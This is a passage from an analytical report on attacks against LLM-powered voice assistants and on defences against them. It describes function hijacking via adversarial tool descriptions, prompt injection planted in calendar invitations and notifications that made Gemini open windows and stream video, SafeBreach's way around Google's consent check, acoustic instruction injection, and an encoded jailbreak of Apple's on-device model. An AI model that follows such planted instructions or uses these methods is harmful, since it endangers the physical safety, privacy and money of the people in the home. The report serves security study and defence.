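For the middle columns, the researchers built a new string for each request. For the last column, they built one string from several versions of a request and tested it on rewordings they hadn't used to build it, which is closer to what an attacker would face. Strings built for one type of request did not affect others, so someone who tested only requests for music and lights could miss a hijacked weather tool.

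Plain-language descriptions also worked well. The researchers had a larger model write a new tool to suit each request, and the five models chose that tool 79% to 91% of the time, although only 47% to 59% of the calls were valid. On the unseen rewordings, this approach did better than the gibberish in four of five configurations. Whether this is an attack is debatable, since a model that picks the tool whose description fits best is working as intended. The musicians whose song titles match what children shout at their speakers benefit in the same way. An attacker who can guess the request may only need a well-written description. The gibberish is useful when the attacker's tool does something unrelated. An earlier method, which made an existing tool's description sound more appealing, succeeded in at most 10% of these tasks because the tools were too different.

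The attack needs the model's weights, and the researchers did not try it on any closed model, such as those in commercial assistants. Strings built for one open model worked on another only 11% to 28% of the time. Real assistants also choose among far more than four tools. A string trained on tool lists of different lengths still worked more than 85% of the time after the researchers added 25 unrelated tools, but they tested this on only one request, so it is unclear how common that is. Attackers can get the weights if a company builds its assistant on a freely downloadable model, but not from Amazon or Google. However, the model in Alexa+ does decide which add-ons get a request, and this is the kind of choice the attack manipulates.

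### A calendar invitation that opens the windows

While function hijacking requires the attacker to supply a tool, indirect prompt injection requires only sending the victim something the assistant will read. In *Invitation Is All You Need*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) tried this attack on Google's Gemini web and mobile apps and on the Gemini-powered Google Assistant, using their own accounts.

Gemini splits the work among several agents. A central language model, the orchestrator, plans what to do and calls specialised agents for the calendar, e-mail, home devices and the phone's own functions. Google had put barriers between the agents so that none could launch another, and each kept its working text private, passing only its final output to the orchestrator.

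The attacker sent a calendar invitation with instructions in its title. When the user asked about upcoming meetings, the calendar agent returned the titles, and the instructions reached the orchestrator along with the real appointments. Google's design made it hard to trigger another agent immediately, so the attacker wrote the instructions to take effect later in the conversation, after an ordinary reply from the user. By then, the orchestrator treated them as part of the conversation and called the home agent.

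The researchers opened the windows in an apartment, switched on its boiler and controlled its lights. On Android phones, they also started a Zoom call that streamed video of the victim, found the victim's approximate location and sent the titles of meetings and e-mails to a server they controlled. The attacker needed only the victim's e-mail address but, depending on the victim's calendar settings, might also have to be someone the victim already knew.

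The paper describes 14 attack scenarios but reports experiments for only 11. For the other three, it takes the disinformation scenario from an earlier blog post and infers phishing and a self-spreading e-mail worm from what the tested attacks achieved.

To rate the scenarios, Nassi and colleagues adapted a standard for assessing security risks in cars. The impact of an attack is the worst of four ratings (financial, operational, safety and privacy), and its likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3. For most scenarios these scores were:

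| Factor | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 3 | a laptop is enough |
| Expertise | 2 | about that of a computer science graduate |
| Opportunity | 3 | works at any time |
| Knowledge | 2 | the victim's e-mail address |
| Preparation | 3 | less than a day |
| User's involvement | 2 | a routine question |

The average is 15/6, or 2.5, which counts as "very likely" because it is at least 2.4. Opening the windows was rated critical because a burglar could climb in and someone could photograph the resident. Deleting a calendar event was rated medium.

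The paper rates 73% of the threats as high to critical risk. Its own list gives ten of 14, or 71%; the published figure fits 11 of 15, perhaps because the results table lists the Zoom attack twice. The percentage describes the researchers' list of scenarios and doesn't measure how often such attacks happen, and "very likely" here means easy to carry out. The paper also doesn't report how many attempts succeeded. The physical effects are still hard to dismiss, because they happened on a product that anyone could use, without access to the model or any special equipment.

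### Google's repairs and what got past them

The three researchers reported their findings in February 2025. In June 2025, Google described five layers of protection for Gemini:

- classifiers that look for malicious instructions in the content Gemini reads;
- extra instructions that remind the model to keep to the user's task;
- a filter that removes suspicious links and cleans up formatting that could hide them;
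- confirmation questions before sensitive actions;
- notices that tell users when Google has blocked something.

Nassi and colleagues write that these layers either did not work or were not in place during their study. In its reply, Google called the attacks "theoretical", although the experiments had opened real windows. But it said it had sped up its work because of them. It extended the confirmation questions to risky operations on Workspace data, across apps and on devices, and improved its link checks and classifiers. It then reran the original attacks with many variations to make sure they failed.

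The researchers rescored the risks as if an assistant had a set of defences they recommended, which overlaps with Google's. They reasoned that an attacker would then need a cluster of graphics processors, expert knowledge of AI and months of work. This lowered the average score to about 1.17, just under the 1.2 limit of the "unlikely" band, and all the risks fell to medium or below. These scores were estimates, and nobody had tested them by attacking the improved system.

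Seven weeks after Google's statement, SafeBreach's *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026) reported a successful attack. The security company, where Yair worked, had moved from calendar invitations to message notifications, which Gemini reads aloud on request. Any app that can deliver a message to a phone could carry the planted text, so the attacker had far more ways to reach Gemini.

Google had by then blocked the delayed actions that opened the windows. SafeBreach inferred by trial and error that the new check probably compared the assistant's last output with the user's reply to judge whether the user had agreed to the action. But the check used the recorded conversation, and the researchers found ways to make the record differ from what the user had heard or understood. The user said yes to a harmless question, and the system recorded consent to something else. The researchers could again control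 home devices and start a video stream, and could also plant false information in Gemini's long-term memory, which their earlier attacks had not done.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Nassi and colleagues report the calendar and e-mail attacks to Google |
| June 2025 | Google announces its layered defences and says it has deployed fixes |
| August 2025 | SafeBreach reports the attack through notifications |
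| November 2025 | Google confirms that an improved classifier stops it |
| January 2026 | Miggo Security discloses another flaw involving calendar invitations |
| June 2026 | SafeBreach publishes its findings |

The Hacker News (2026) reported that Miggo's attack got around Google Calendar's privacy controls with instructions hidden in an ordinary invitation. The attack gave an outsider access to private meeting details and could create deceptive events.

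Each repair seems to have worked against the attack that prompted it. But a classifier recognises malicious text partly from examples, and attackers can write new text. SafeBreach blames the design, in which one model receives the system's instructions and the user's conversation together, so an attacker only has to look legitimate enough. That is plausible, although a security company benefits when problems persist. The consent check had a more specific flaw, which a company could fix without redesigning the model. It accepted an answer from people who didn't know what they were agreeing to, as did the Echo that asked for confirmation before sending a family's conversation to a contact in 2018.

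### Instructions played while the user is speaking

Planted text reaches a voice assistant through its services, but sound can reach it directly. A model that processes audio takes in the user's voice and any other sound in the room as one signal. In *Piggybacking on Perception*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether someone nearby could inject an instruction while the user was talking. Most older acoustic attacks assumed the device would hear the malicious audio in isolation.

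They wrote 200 pairs of instructions, one from the user and one from the attacker, covering eight situations such as smart-home control and money management. They turned both into speech, disguised the attacker's in ten ways and mixed the two recordings. They also made the attacker's instruction louder, compressed it to fit within the time the user was speaking, and began it with a phrase that made it sound like an update to the task. They then gave the mixtures to eleven models in a test environment with more than 50 simulated tools, and used another model to judge from the tool calls whose instruction each had followed.

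On average, the models followed the attacker 49.4% of the time. The disguise made a large difference:

| How the researchers disguised the instruction | Followed the attacker | With the researchers' defence |
|---|---|---|
| carried on ultrasound | 81.6% | 34.0% |
| spoken in a foreign language | 72.4% | 29.0% |
| spoken in a dialect | 56.2% | 18.8% |
| speeded up | 42.3% | 20.4% |
| whispered | 5.8% | 0.6% |

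A foreign-language instruction is the simplest of these. The user can hear it but may not understand it, while a multilingual model does. The attack exploits the same language ability that helps an assistant serve a bilingual household.

Gemini 3 Pro followed the attacker most often, at 69.1%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite least often, at 27.0%. But without any attack, Flash-Lite carried out only 42% of the user's instructions correctly, compared with 93% for Gemini 3 Pro. Flash-Lite probably seemed resistant because it often failed to follow anyone's instructions. Across all 11 models, the two rates have a correlation of about 0.8, so the models that served the user best were mostly also the easiest to hijack. But susceptibility doesn't have to grow with ability. Qwen3-Omni-Flash had the best score on ordinary instructions, 93.5%, and still followed the attacker less often than average, at 45.1%.

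Even failed attacks did harm. When the audio included the attacker's voice, the models correctly carried out an average of 25% of user instructions, down from 76%.

These figures come from files mixed on a computer, and attacks that work on files have often failed when played through a loudspeaker, as in the 2023 replay tests on Siri, Google Home and other devices. Liu and colleagues' attacks failed less often. Their average success rate was 69% with the loudspeaker half a metre from the device and pointed straight at it, and 28% when the sound came from the side. A foreign-language instruction worked in 10 of 12 single trials at distances of two to five metres.

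The researchers also tested the attacks on a product, the Doubao AI Smartphone, with 20 volunteers from their own laboratory who didn't know when an attack would come. Ultrasonic instructions succeeded about 60% of the time, and few volunteers noticed them. The ultrasonic attack required a signal generator, an amplifier and a special loudspeaker, which would be hard to hide in a home. In one case, the phone shared its user's live location and texted the link to the attacker. The researchers reported their findings to the makers of Doubao and Qwen, but do not claim that either company has confirmed or fixed the problem.

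Their defence separates the voices in a recording, compares them and blocks the request if a different speaker seems to be giving an instruction. It cut the average success rate over the ten disguises from 49% to about 14%. It rarely raised a false alarm in a park or on a bus, but it flagged 14% of harmless requests in a cafeteria and 35% in a meeting room, where other people are talking anyway. The researchers expect it to be less reliable against an attacker who replays or clones the user's own voice.

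The attack didn't require any access to the models. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (2026) goes further, with instructions that listeners can't perceive, but Liu and colleagues describe this method as depending on knowledge of the model's internals.

### Apple's model on the phone

Apple runs a small language model on its devices, and apps can use it through an interface that the operating system controls. *Is That a Bad Apple in Your Pocket?*, by researchers at RSAC, the company behind the RSA security conference, describes an attack on this model. The researchers believe that Apple filters both the model's input and its output.

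They used a string that looks like gibberish to people but makes a language model carry out whatever instruction accompanies it. They also encoded text in a way that the filters didn't recognise. The combination succeeded with 76 of 100 randomly chosen prompts.

RSAC found no way for users or apps to read this model's weights, yet a string of this kind still worked. Belkhiter and colleagues needed the weights to produce their gibberish, so Apple's case suggests that keeping them secret is not complete protection. However, the published example only made the model insult the user. RSAC argues that an attacker could also have manipulated data in apps that use the model, such as fitness records or family videos, but its account does not demonstrate this. RSAC attacked the model that apps use and did not try the attack by voice or through Siri.

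RSAC reported the problem in October 2025, and Apple hardened its systems in iOS 26.4 and macOS 26.4. RSAC estimated that between 100,000 and a million people had been using vulnerable apps. It based this on the number of App Store reviews, assuming that 0.5% to 5% of customers write one, so the true number of users could easily be higher or lower.

### Alexa+ and attacks outside the laboratory

No outside researchers appear to have published a comparable attack on Alexa+. Amazon has tested it internally, according to The Register's *How Amazon red-teamed Alexa+ to keep your kids from ordering 50 pizzas* (2025), which also raised the possibility of a hijacked assistant turning on an oven. The lack of published attacks is weak evidence that Alexa+ is safer than Gemini, because Alexa+ also connects a language model to home devices and to services whose descriptions other companies write, and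 researchers may have tried Google's assistant first.

There is also no confirmed case of a criminal using any of these methods against voice assistant users. Nassi and colleagues attacked only themselves, Google says it fixed the flaw behind SafeBreach's attack months before the details were published, and RSAC saw no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw in Apple's model. Prompt injection has worked on other live products, though. In 2023, people got Microsoft's Bing Chat to reveal its hidden instructions, including its code name, Sydney, and did the same with Snapchat's chatbot. Those users were prying into the services, which embarrassed the companies somewhat, and they had every reason to post the results.

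A victim of a planted calendar entry would have less to report. If the boiler came on while the assistant was listing the day's meetings, most people would suspect a fault in the boiler or the app.

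## Which defences help, and what do they cost?

Every defence also stops some commands that the owner meant, because an assistant has to accept loosely phrased requests to be useful. Bispham points out that this conflicts with the basic security rule of distrusting user input. Retraining on altered commands helps mostly against alterations like those in the training data, so the other defences have to be designed on the assumption that an attacker will sometimes fool the model.

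### Refusing requests that don't fit

Out-of-scope detection protects mainly against someone who speaks or plays a disguised command near the device, such as "She didn't clear off on my account". It can't stop a visitor who says "transfer forty pounds to Alice", because that is a normal banking request. It also doesn't prevent skill squatting, because the squatter's skill accepts the request.

*An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) compared three ways to detect unsupported requests. The first is a confidence threshold, as in Amazon Lex. The second adds an extra intent trained on examples of unsupported requests. The third uses one classifier to decide whether the system supports the request and another to choose the intent.

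The data set, now known as CLINC150, has 22,500 requests for 150 intents in ten subject areas, including banking and travel. It also has 1,200 out-of-scope requests, such as "how are my sports teams doing". The table shows the results for a classifier built on BERT.

| Method | Supported requests classified correctly | Out-of-scope requests caught |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 96.2% | 52.3% |
| Extra intent, 100 training examples | 96.9% | 40.3% |
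| Extra intent, 250 training examples | 96.7% | 59.2% |
| Two classifiers, better of two versions | 94.4% | 46.5% |

The Rasa toolkit had the best result of any system, catching 66% of out-of-scope requests when it had an extra intent for them and 250 examples. Such examples are expensive to collect, because about three in ten of the requests people wrote to be out of scope turned out to be in scope. A threshold needs no such examples, but it can be erratic. Rasa's threshold caught 31% of out-of-scope requests with 100 training examples per intent, and 1% with 50.

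Language models have since become better at detecting out-of-scope requests. In *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (Rodrigues and Vas, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 85.6% of them when given the list of CLINC150 intents and no training examples. A trained classifier built on RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, caught 58.1%.

Accuracy on supported requests was 89.2% for Claude Haiku and 96.0% for RoBERTa, although the paper describes the two as comparable. The models' other scores imply that Claude Haiku wrongly rejected about 3.5% of supported requests, and RoBERTa about 0.2%. Claude Haiku took 981 milliseconds to answer a typical request, and RoBERTa took 2.4 milliseconds. People would notice a delay of nearly a second in a spoken conversation.

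### Requests that nearly fit

CLINC150 is an easy test of out-of-scope detection for a bank. In *Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?*, Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2021) checked 100 of its out-of-scope requests and found that only four were about banking. They made a harder test by removing five of the 15 banking intents, including transfers, from the classifier's list, so that requests for those five became out-of-scope but were still about banking.

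A RoBERTa classifier trained on five examples per intent, with a threshold for rejecting requests, caught 97.0% of the unrelated requests but only 78.4% of the unsupported banking requests. On a larger banking data set with 50 supported intents, it caught 83.1% of the unsupported banking requests. But it should have accepted more than half of the requests it rejected.

Shared words such as "bill" explain only part of the confusion. When the researchers hid the words that two intents had in common, the classifier still mixed up most of the same pairs. Even with five words hidden from a question about when a water bill was due, it classified the question as a request for the bill's balance with 84% confidence.

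Language models have a similar problem with tool calls. *Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a refund when the only available tool transfers money. The researchers wrote 5,050 cases in which the tool could not do what the user wanted but its parameters fitted the request. One case pairs a question about a PlayStation game in Canada with a tool that looks up Nintendo Switch games by title and region.

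Five open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters called the wrong tool in 10.5% to 41.9% of cases. With a randomly chosen tool, the rate was below 0.2%. The error rate reached 90.4% for one model when the researchers added more tool parameters that the request could fill. For example, "Refund Alice's forty pounds" contains the name and amount that a transfer tool needs.

These were small models that answered without reasoning first, and adjusting their internal workings removed about 80% of the errors. Larger models also make this mistake. According to *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026), leading models declined to call a tool in 80.2% of cases where none of the available tools was relevant.

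An attacker can make an off-topic request look relevant to an assistant's purpose. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) set up 21 single-purpose assistants on 20 open-weight models and asked them exam questions on other subjects. The models failed to refuse 12% of these questions, and 71% after another model had reworded them to look relevant.

Stricter models also refused more legitimate questions. Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model refused 76% of the reworded English questions, but also 27% of legitimate ones. The largest Qwen-3 model accepted 99% of legitimate questions but refused only 29% of the reworded ones. Reminding a model of its purpose alongside the question improved refusals, by as much as 41% for one Llama model. The study tested questions rather than commands, so it's unclear how often the same trick would trigger an action.

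### Confidence scores and clarifying questions

A threshold also depends on a score that an attacker may be able to raise. *Ranked but Not Stopped* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models that sorted news articles by topic, using planted text meant to change the answer. A threshold meant to reject no more than 5% of ordinary articles missed 51% to 70% of the successful manipulations on three commercially hosted models, and at least 99% when the planted text was written with the threshold in mind. The models were nearly certain about most ordinary articles, so a threshold that accepted 95% of them had to be low, and many manipulated answers scored above it.

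Developers also have to choose whether to get the confidence score by asking a language model how sure it is or by reading the probabilities it assigns to the words of each possible label. Cook and Song (2026), in *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, compared these two methods and repeated sampling on eleven open models. Correct answers scored higher than wrong ones 74% to 77% of the time with the probabilities, and 57% to 66% of the time with stated confidence and repeated sampling, where 50% is no better than chance.

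Instead of rejecting an uncertain request, a system can pass it to a language model. In *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing*, Zaera, Popa and colleagues (2025) use a fast classifier for most requests and measure how far each request is from the training examples. If it is too far, a language model chooses between the classifier's three best guesses and "out of scope". Using the language model only for these requests saves time and money, but it still makes mistakes. When it decided every case in a test on real requests to a company's own system, it caught 70% of out-of-scope requests, and only 51% of the requests it rejected were really out of scope.

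The assistant can also ask the user to clarify a request. *Conformal Intent Classification and Clarification for Fast and Accurate Intent Recognition* (den Hengst and Altmeyer, 2024) describes a way to turn the classifier's uncertainty into a question such as "Do you want to pay a bill or transfer money?" A developer can choose how often the question must include the right intent, such as 95% of the time. That guarantee holds for requests like the ones used to set it up, so it doesn't cover an attacker's sentences. Still, a question spoken aloud could alert someone at home to an attack.

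### Ten attacks in a million commands

Even a good detector can be a poor bargain when attacks are rare. Suppose an assistant receives a million commands, ten of them hostile, and a detector catches 95% of hostile commands and wrongly rejects 1% of genuine ones. It stops nine or ten attacks and blocks about 10,000 genuine commands. The probability that a rejected command is hostile is

$$P(\text{hostile}\mid\text{rejected})=\frac{0.95\times 10}{0.95\times 10+0.01\times 999{,}990}\approx 0.00095$$

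or about one in 1,050. For half of the rejections to be attacks, the detector could wrongly reject only about one genuine command in 100,000.

The next table applies measured rates from CLINC150 to the same million commands. All three real detectors catch fewer out-of-scope commands than the hypothetical one, and two of them also wrongly reject more supported commands. One set of rates comes from *Agentic Clustering* (2026), in which a language model used categories that other models had devised. It caught 891 of 1,000 out-of-scope requests and wrongly rejected 96 of 4,500 supported ones.

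| Detector | Catches | Wrongly rejects | Genuine commands blocked | Attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 95% | 1% | 10,000 | 9.5 |
| Agentic Clustering | 89.1% | 2.1% | 21,300 | 8.9 |
| Claude Haiku, Rodrigues and Vas | 85.6% | 3.5% | 35,000 | 8.6 |
| RoBERTa, Rodrigues and Vas | 58.1% | 0.2% | 2,400 | 5.8 |

The last column makes the detectors look better than they would against real attackers, because the people who wrote CLINC150's out-of-scope requests weren't trying to fool anything. RoBERTa catches the fewest of these requests, but it blocks far fewer genuine commands than the others for each attack it stops.

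Larson and colleagues considered wrong rejections less serious than missed ones, because the user can try again. That is reasonable for a chatbot. Schneider, Mercier and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Fallbacks Are Failures*, studied a German smartwatch assistant for older and chronically ill people that also places emergency calls. Having to repeat a request to that assistant could have worse consequences than a few seconds' delay.

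About 6% to 7% of requests to the smartwatch triggered its fallback. After removing duplicates, the researchers sorted 3,030 of these utterances by hand. Around 71% were speech that wasn't meant for the assistant, such as background conversation, so the fallback was usually right. But 24% were clear requests for something the assistant could do. These percentages count each distinct utterance once, so they don't show exactly what share of requests was wrongly sent to the fallback.

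A small classifier kept 90% of intended requests and, judging by its published scores, let through about 9% of unintended speech. It outperformed three small language models and took about 40 milliseconds, mostly to convert the words into numbers. Language models are therefore not always the better choice for this job, especially when a company has thousands of labelled examples from its own users.

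A strict check blocks fewer genuine commands if the assistant applies it only to commands that could do serious harm. If 10,000 of the million commands move money or open doors, and all ten attacks are among them, the hypothetical detector blocks about 100 genuine commands and still stops the same nine or ten attacks.

### Checking who is speaking

Once the assistant has an intent, it can check the speaker's identity if the command is risky enough. Speaker verification compares the voice with a stored sample of the owner's voice and accepts it if the two are similar enough. This protects against visitors, televisions and calls on loudspeaker, but not against planted text, which takes effect while the real owner is using the assistant, or a malicious skill that the owner has opened.

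The accuracy of a voice check is usually measured by its equal error rate. Making the check stricter rejects the owner more often, while loosening it admits more strangers, and the equal error rate is the error rate at the setting where both mistakes are equally common. *InterBias-SV* (2026) averaged results over a set of voice-comparison models and reported a rate of 10.8% on clean recordings from a public speech collection. The rate was 16.7% when both samples were slow, 19.2% when both were fast, and about 34% when one was fast and the other was at normal speed.

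An owner who recorded the sample calmly and later gives a hurried command could therefore face an error rate three times as high. At 34%, the check would reject the owner about a third of the time and accept a stranger just as often. A bank would choose a stricter setting, which would reject the owner even more often.

The same study tested speakers with dysarthria, a condition that makes it difficult to control the muscles used in speech. Their equal error rates were 30% to 33%, compared with 32% for speakers without the condition in the same collection. The result shows no disadvantage for people with dysarthria, but rates that high would make the check useless for both groups.

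*As Biased as You Measure* (2024) cites several studies that found bias in speaker recognition by accent, age, gender, race and nationality. It notes that institutions already use the technology to authorise payments and to confirm that pensioners are alive. An overall error rate can hide such differences. For transcription, *How to Evaluate Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) found that the overall rate did not reflect how well a system worked for particular groups of speakers.

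Poor transcription also makes the earlier checks less accurate. Rodrigues and Vas added noise to 120 synthetic commands until the recogniser got 29% of the words wrong. The accuracy of a simple word-based classifier fell from 92.5% to 80.0%, while Claude Haiku's fell from 98.3% to 92.5%. The checks would presumably also be less accurate for a child or a person with an unfamiliar accent whose words the recogniser often gets wrong, even in a quiet room. A language model might help these users most, but it would take longer to answer.

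An attacker who prepares can also copy the owner's voice. *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (2026) tested a leading verification model that wrongly accepted other people only 0.01% of the time. Cloned voices from all three voice-cloning systems got past it at high rates. The cloning needed 10 to 30 minutes of the target's speech and less than two hours on one consumer graphics card. A voice check is still useful against a guest or an advertisement, but it is weak protection for a public figure with hours of interviews online.

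### What a confirmation has to say

Asking before a risky action can stop more kinds of attack than a voice check, because it doesn't depend on how the misunderstanding came about. It works only if the user can hear from the question what is wrong. "Shall I go ahead?" would sound fine to someone who had just asked for a transfer to Alice, even if the assistant had chosen the wrong Alice. The details that the question needs depend on what could have gone wrong:

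| What went wrong | What the question has to name |
|---|---|
| The assistant chose to pay a bill instead of making a transfer | the action |
| The recogniser marked "forty" in "a hundred and forty" | the amount |
| Entity resolution chose the wrong Alice | the full name on the record, and perhaps the last payment to her |
| Alexa opened "The Truth Bank Skill" | the service, in an announcement that the skill can't imitate |
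| A calendar entry contained the instruction | the source, such as "An invitation asks me to open the windows" |

Ordinary software should write the confirmation question from the tool call it is about to carry out. If the language model writes it, an attacker who has misled the model may be able to change the question too. SafeBreach's attack on Gemini's consent check exploited a similar mismatch between the question and the action.

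A confirmation prompt offers weak protection if it accepts a bare "yes", because people say it, or something like it, all the time. In 2018 an Echo sent a family's conversation to a contact after taking the word "right" in background talk as confirmation. Some of Nassi and colleagues' attacks on Gemini began when the user said a routine word such as "thanks" or "great". An assistant that asks the user to repeat a detail, such as the payee's surname, would be much harder to trigger by accident.

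Repeating a surname doesn't stop a person in the room, who can hear the question and answer it. A reply in a human voice may also come from a loudspeaker. In *Alexa versus Alexa* (2022), Echo devices obeyed commands that researchers played through the devices' own loudspeakers. This worked 99% of the time with obstacles close to the device and a flaw that kept the volume up, and more than half the time on average in other settings. For large payments, the assistant should therefore ask for something that neither a bystander nor a loudspeaker can provide, such as approval in the banking app on the owner's phone. That largely defeats the purpose of a voice command for someone who can't easily use a phone.

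Careful confirmation lengthened calls by more than 20 seconds in Ray and Barres's tests of voice agents. Too many questions also make people less attentive. *Safety Nudges* (2026), a study of warnings in chatbots, cites earlier research showing that interruptions increase stress and effort and that people pay less attention to repeated security warnings. It recommends prioritising serious concerns.

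*Morae* (2025) reproduces instructions for a web-browsing agent that draw a sensible line. The agent must ask for confirmation before the final step of any task that affects the outside world, such as submitting a purchase, but not before adding an item to a cart. For the transfer to Alice, the assistant would ask once, just before sending the money. However, these instructions are part of the text the model reads, so planted text could cause the model to skip the question. A bank can avoid this problem by having its own software refuse any unconfirmed transfer.

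### Countdowns, notices and undo

Nassi and colleagues suggest having assistants sometimes show a countdown and a cancel button before acting, so that the owner may still catch a mistake if every earlier check fails. They call this a last resort and left it out of their estimate of how much defences would reduce the risk, because it relies on the user to stop the attack. A speaker without a screen would have to speak the countdown, and nobody would hear it in an empty home, which is when a burglar would benefit most from open windows.

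They also recommend telling users about everything the assistant has done and offering a way to reverse it, such as a button that closes the windows. Reversal works well for lights and deleted calendar events, but not for a video stream that someone has already watched or an e-mail that has reached a stranger. A bank could make payments reversible by holding each voice transfer for ten minutes before sending it. This would give the owner time to read the notice, but it would also delay legitimate payments.

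### Reviewing skills

Review protects against dishonest developers, but Amazon's review missed skills whose behaviour developers changed on their own servers after approval. A store could retest skills at random intervals, but this would be expensive because a tester has to hold a conversation with each one. A careful attacker could also make a skill behave well until a particular word came up.

A store could also reject confusable names, but here too the rule would mostly affect honest developers, because most of the similar names among Alexa's skills are probably coincidences. Rejecting only names that sound like those of banks, pharmacies and door locks would affect far fewer developers than a general ban, and it would protect the users with the most to lose.

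### Limiting what a misunderstanding can do

Permissions can limit the damage from any of these attackers, even when the assistant has completely misunderstood. Suppose a bank allows voice transfers only to saved payees and only up to £50 a day, and the owner reads the bank's notices within two days. A misled assistant could send at most £100 before the owner noticed. A stranger would gain nothing, although a saved payee, such as a decorator called Alice, still might. The owner would have to use the app to pay a new person or a larger bill.

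The limits have to be in the software that carries out the action, like the predefined database queries in *Aegis*, so that no wording can change them. Amazon's permissions for names and phone numbers were weaker because a skill could bypass them by asking the user aloud.

Nassi and colleagues advise users to switch off every connection they don't need. But they don't want security to depend on this, because most users aren't experts and may not understand what they have allowed. They also argue that a defence should make a function safe to use instead of removing it. For example, someone who bought an assistant to control the heating won't want to disconnect the boiler.

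Most of their recommendations for developers deal with text from outside:

- The assistant asks the user before it acts on anything that involves outside data, and doesn't update its long-term memory after reading such data.
- It runs the request twice, once with the outside text and once without, and asks the user if the results differ.
- It asks again before using a second tool of the same agent in one step.
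- Simple fixed rules look for signs of an attack, such as a symbol that launches another agent.
- Each agent keeps its working text to itself and passes on only its output.

The first two defences could require the assistant to ask the user many questions. "Add the dates in Alice's e-mail to my calendar" gives a different result without the e-mail, so the assistant would ask the user to confirm a request they had just made. Running everything twice also uses more computing power and may take longer.

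The last recommendation is not enough by itself. Gemini's agents already worked this way when Nassi and colleagues attacked them, and the instructions got through in the calendar agent's output. The researchers also estimate that these measures make attacks "unlikely", but they have not tested this. They give every class of attack the same likelihood score, although they list all five measures against attacks that launch apps and only one, the limit on using several tools, against attacks that delete calendar events.

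A stricter design keeps outside text away from the model that chooses actions. One model reads the calendar and can return only fixed kinds of data, such as a start time, a length and a reference number for the title. A second model, which can call tools, receives "appointment 1, 14:00, 30 minutes" but not the title. When the assistant reads out the day's meetings, ordinary software fetches the title and sends it straight to the speech synthesiser. The owner may still hear a malicious title, but it can't make the assistant open the windows.

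This makes the assistant less capable, since it can no longer act on a request like "do what Alice asks in her e-mail". Allowing exceptions for free text would bring the original problem back. The first model can still return a wrong value of the right kind. If the owner says "pay the invoice Alice sent me" and the invoice is forged, the account number will have the correct number of digits but belong to someone else. The separation can't detect that, so another check would have to block the transfer, such as the rule that voice payments go only to saved payees.
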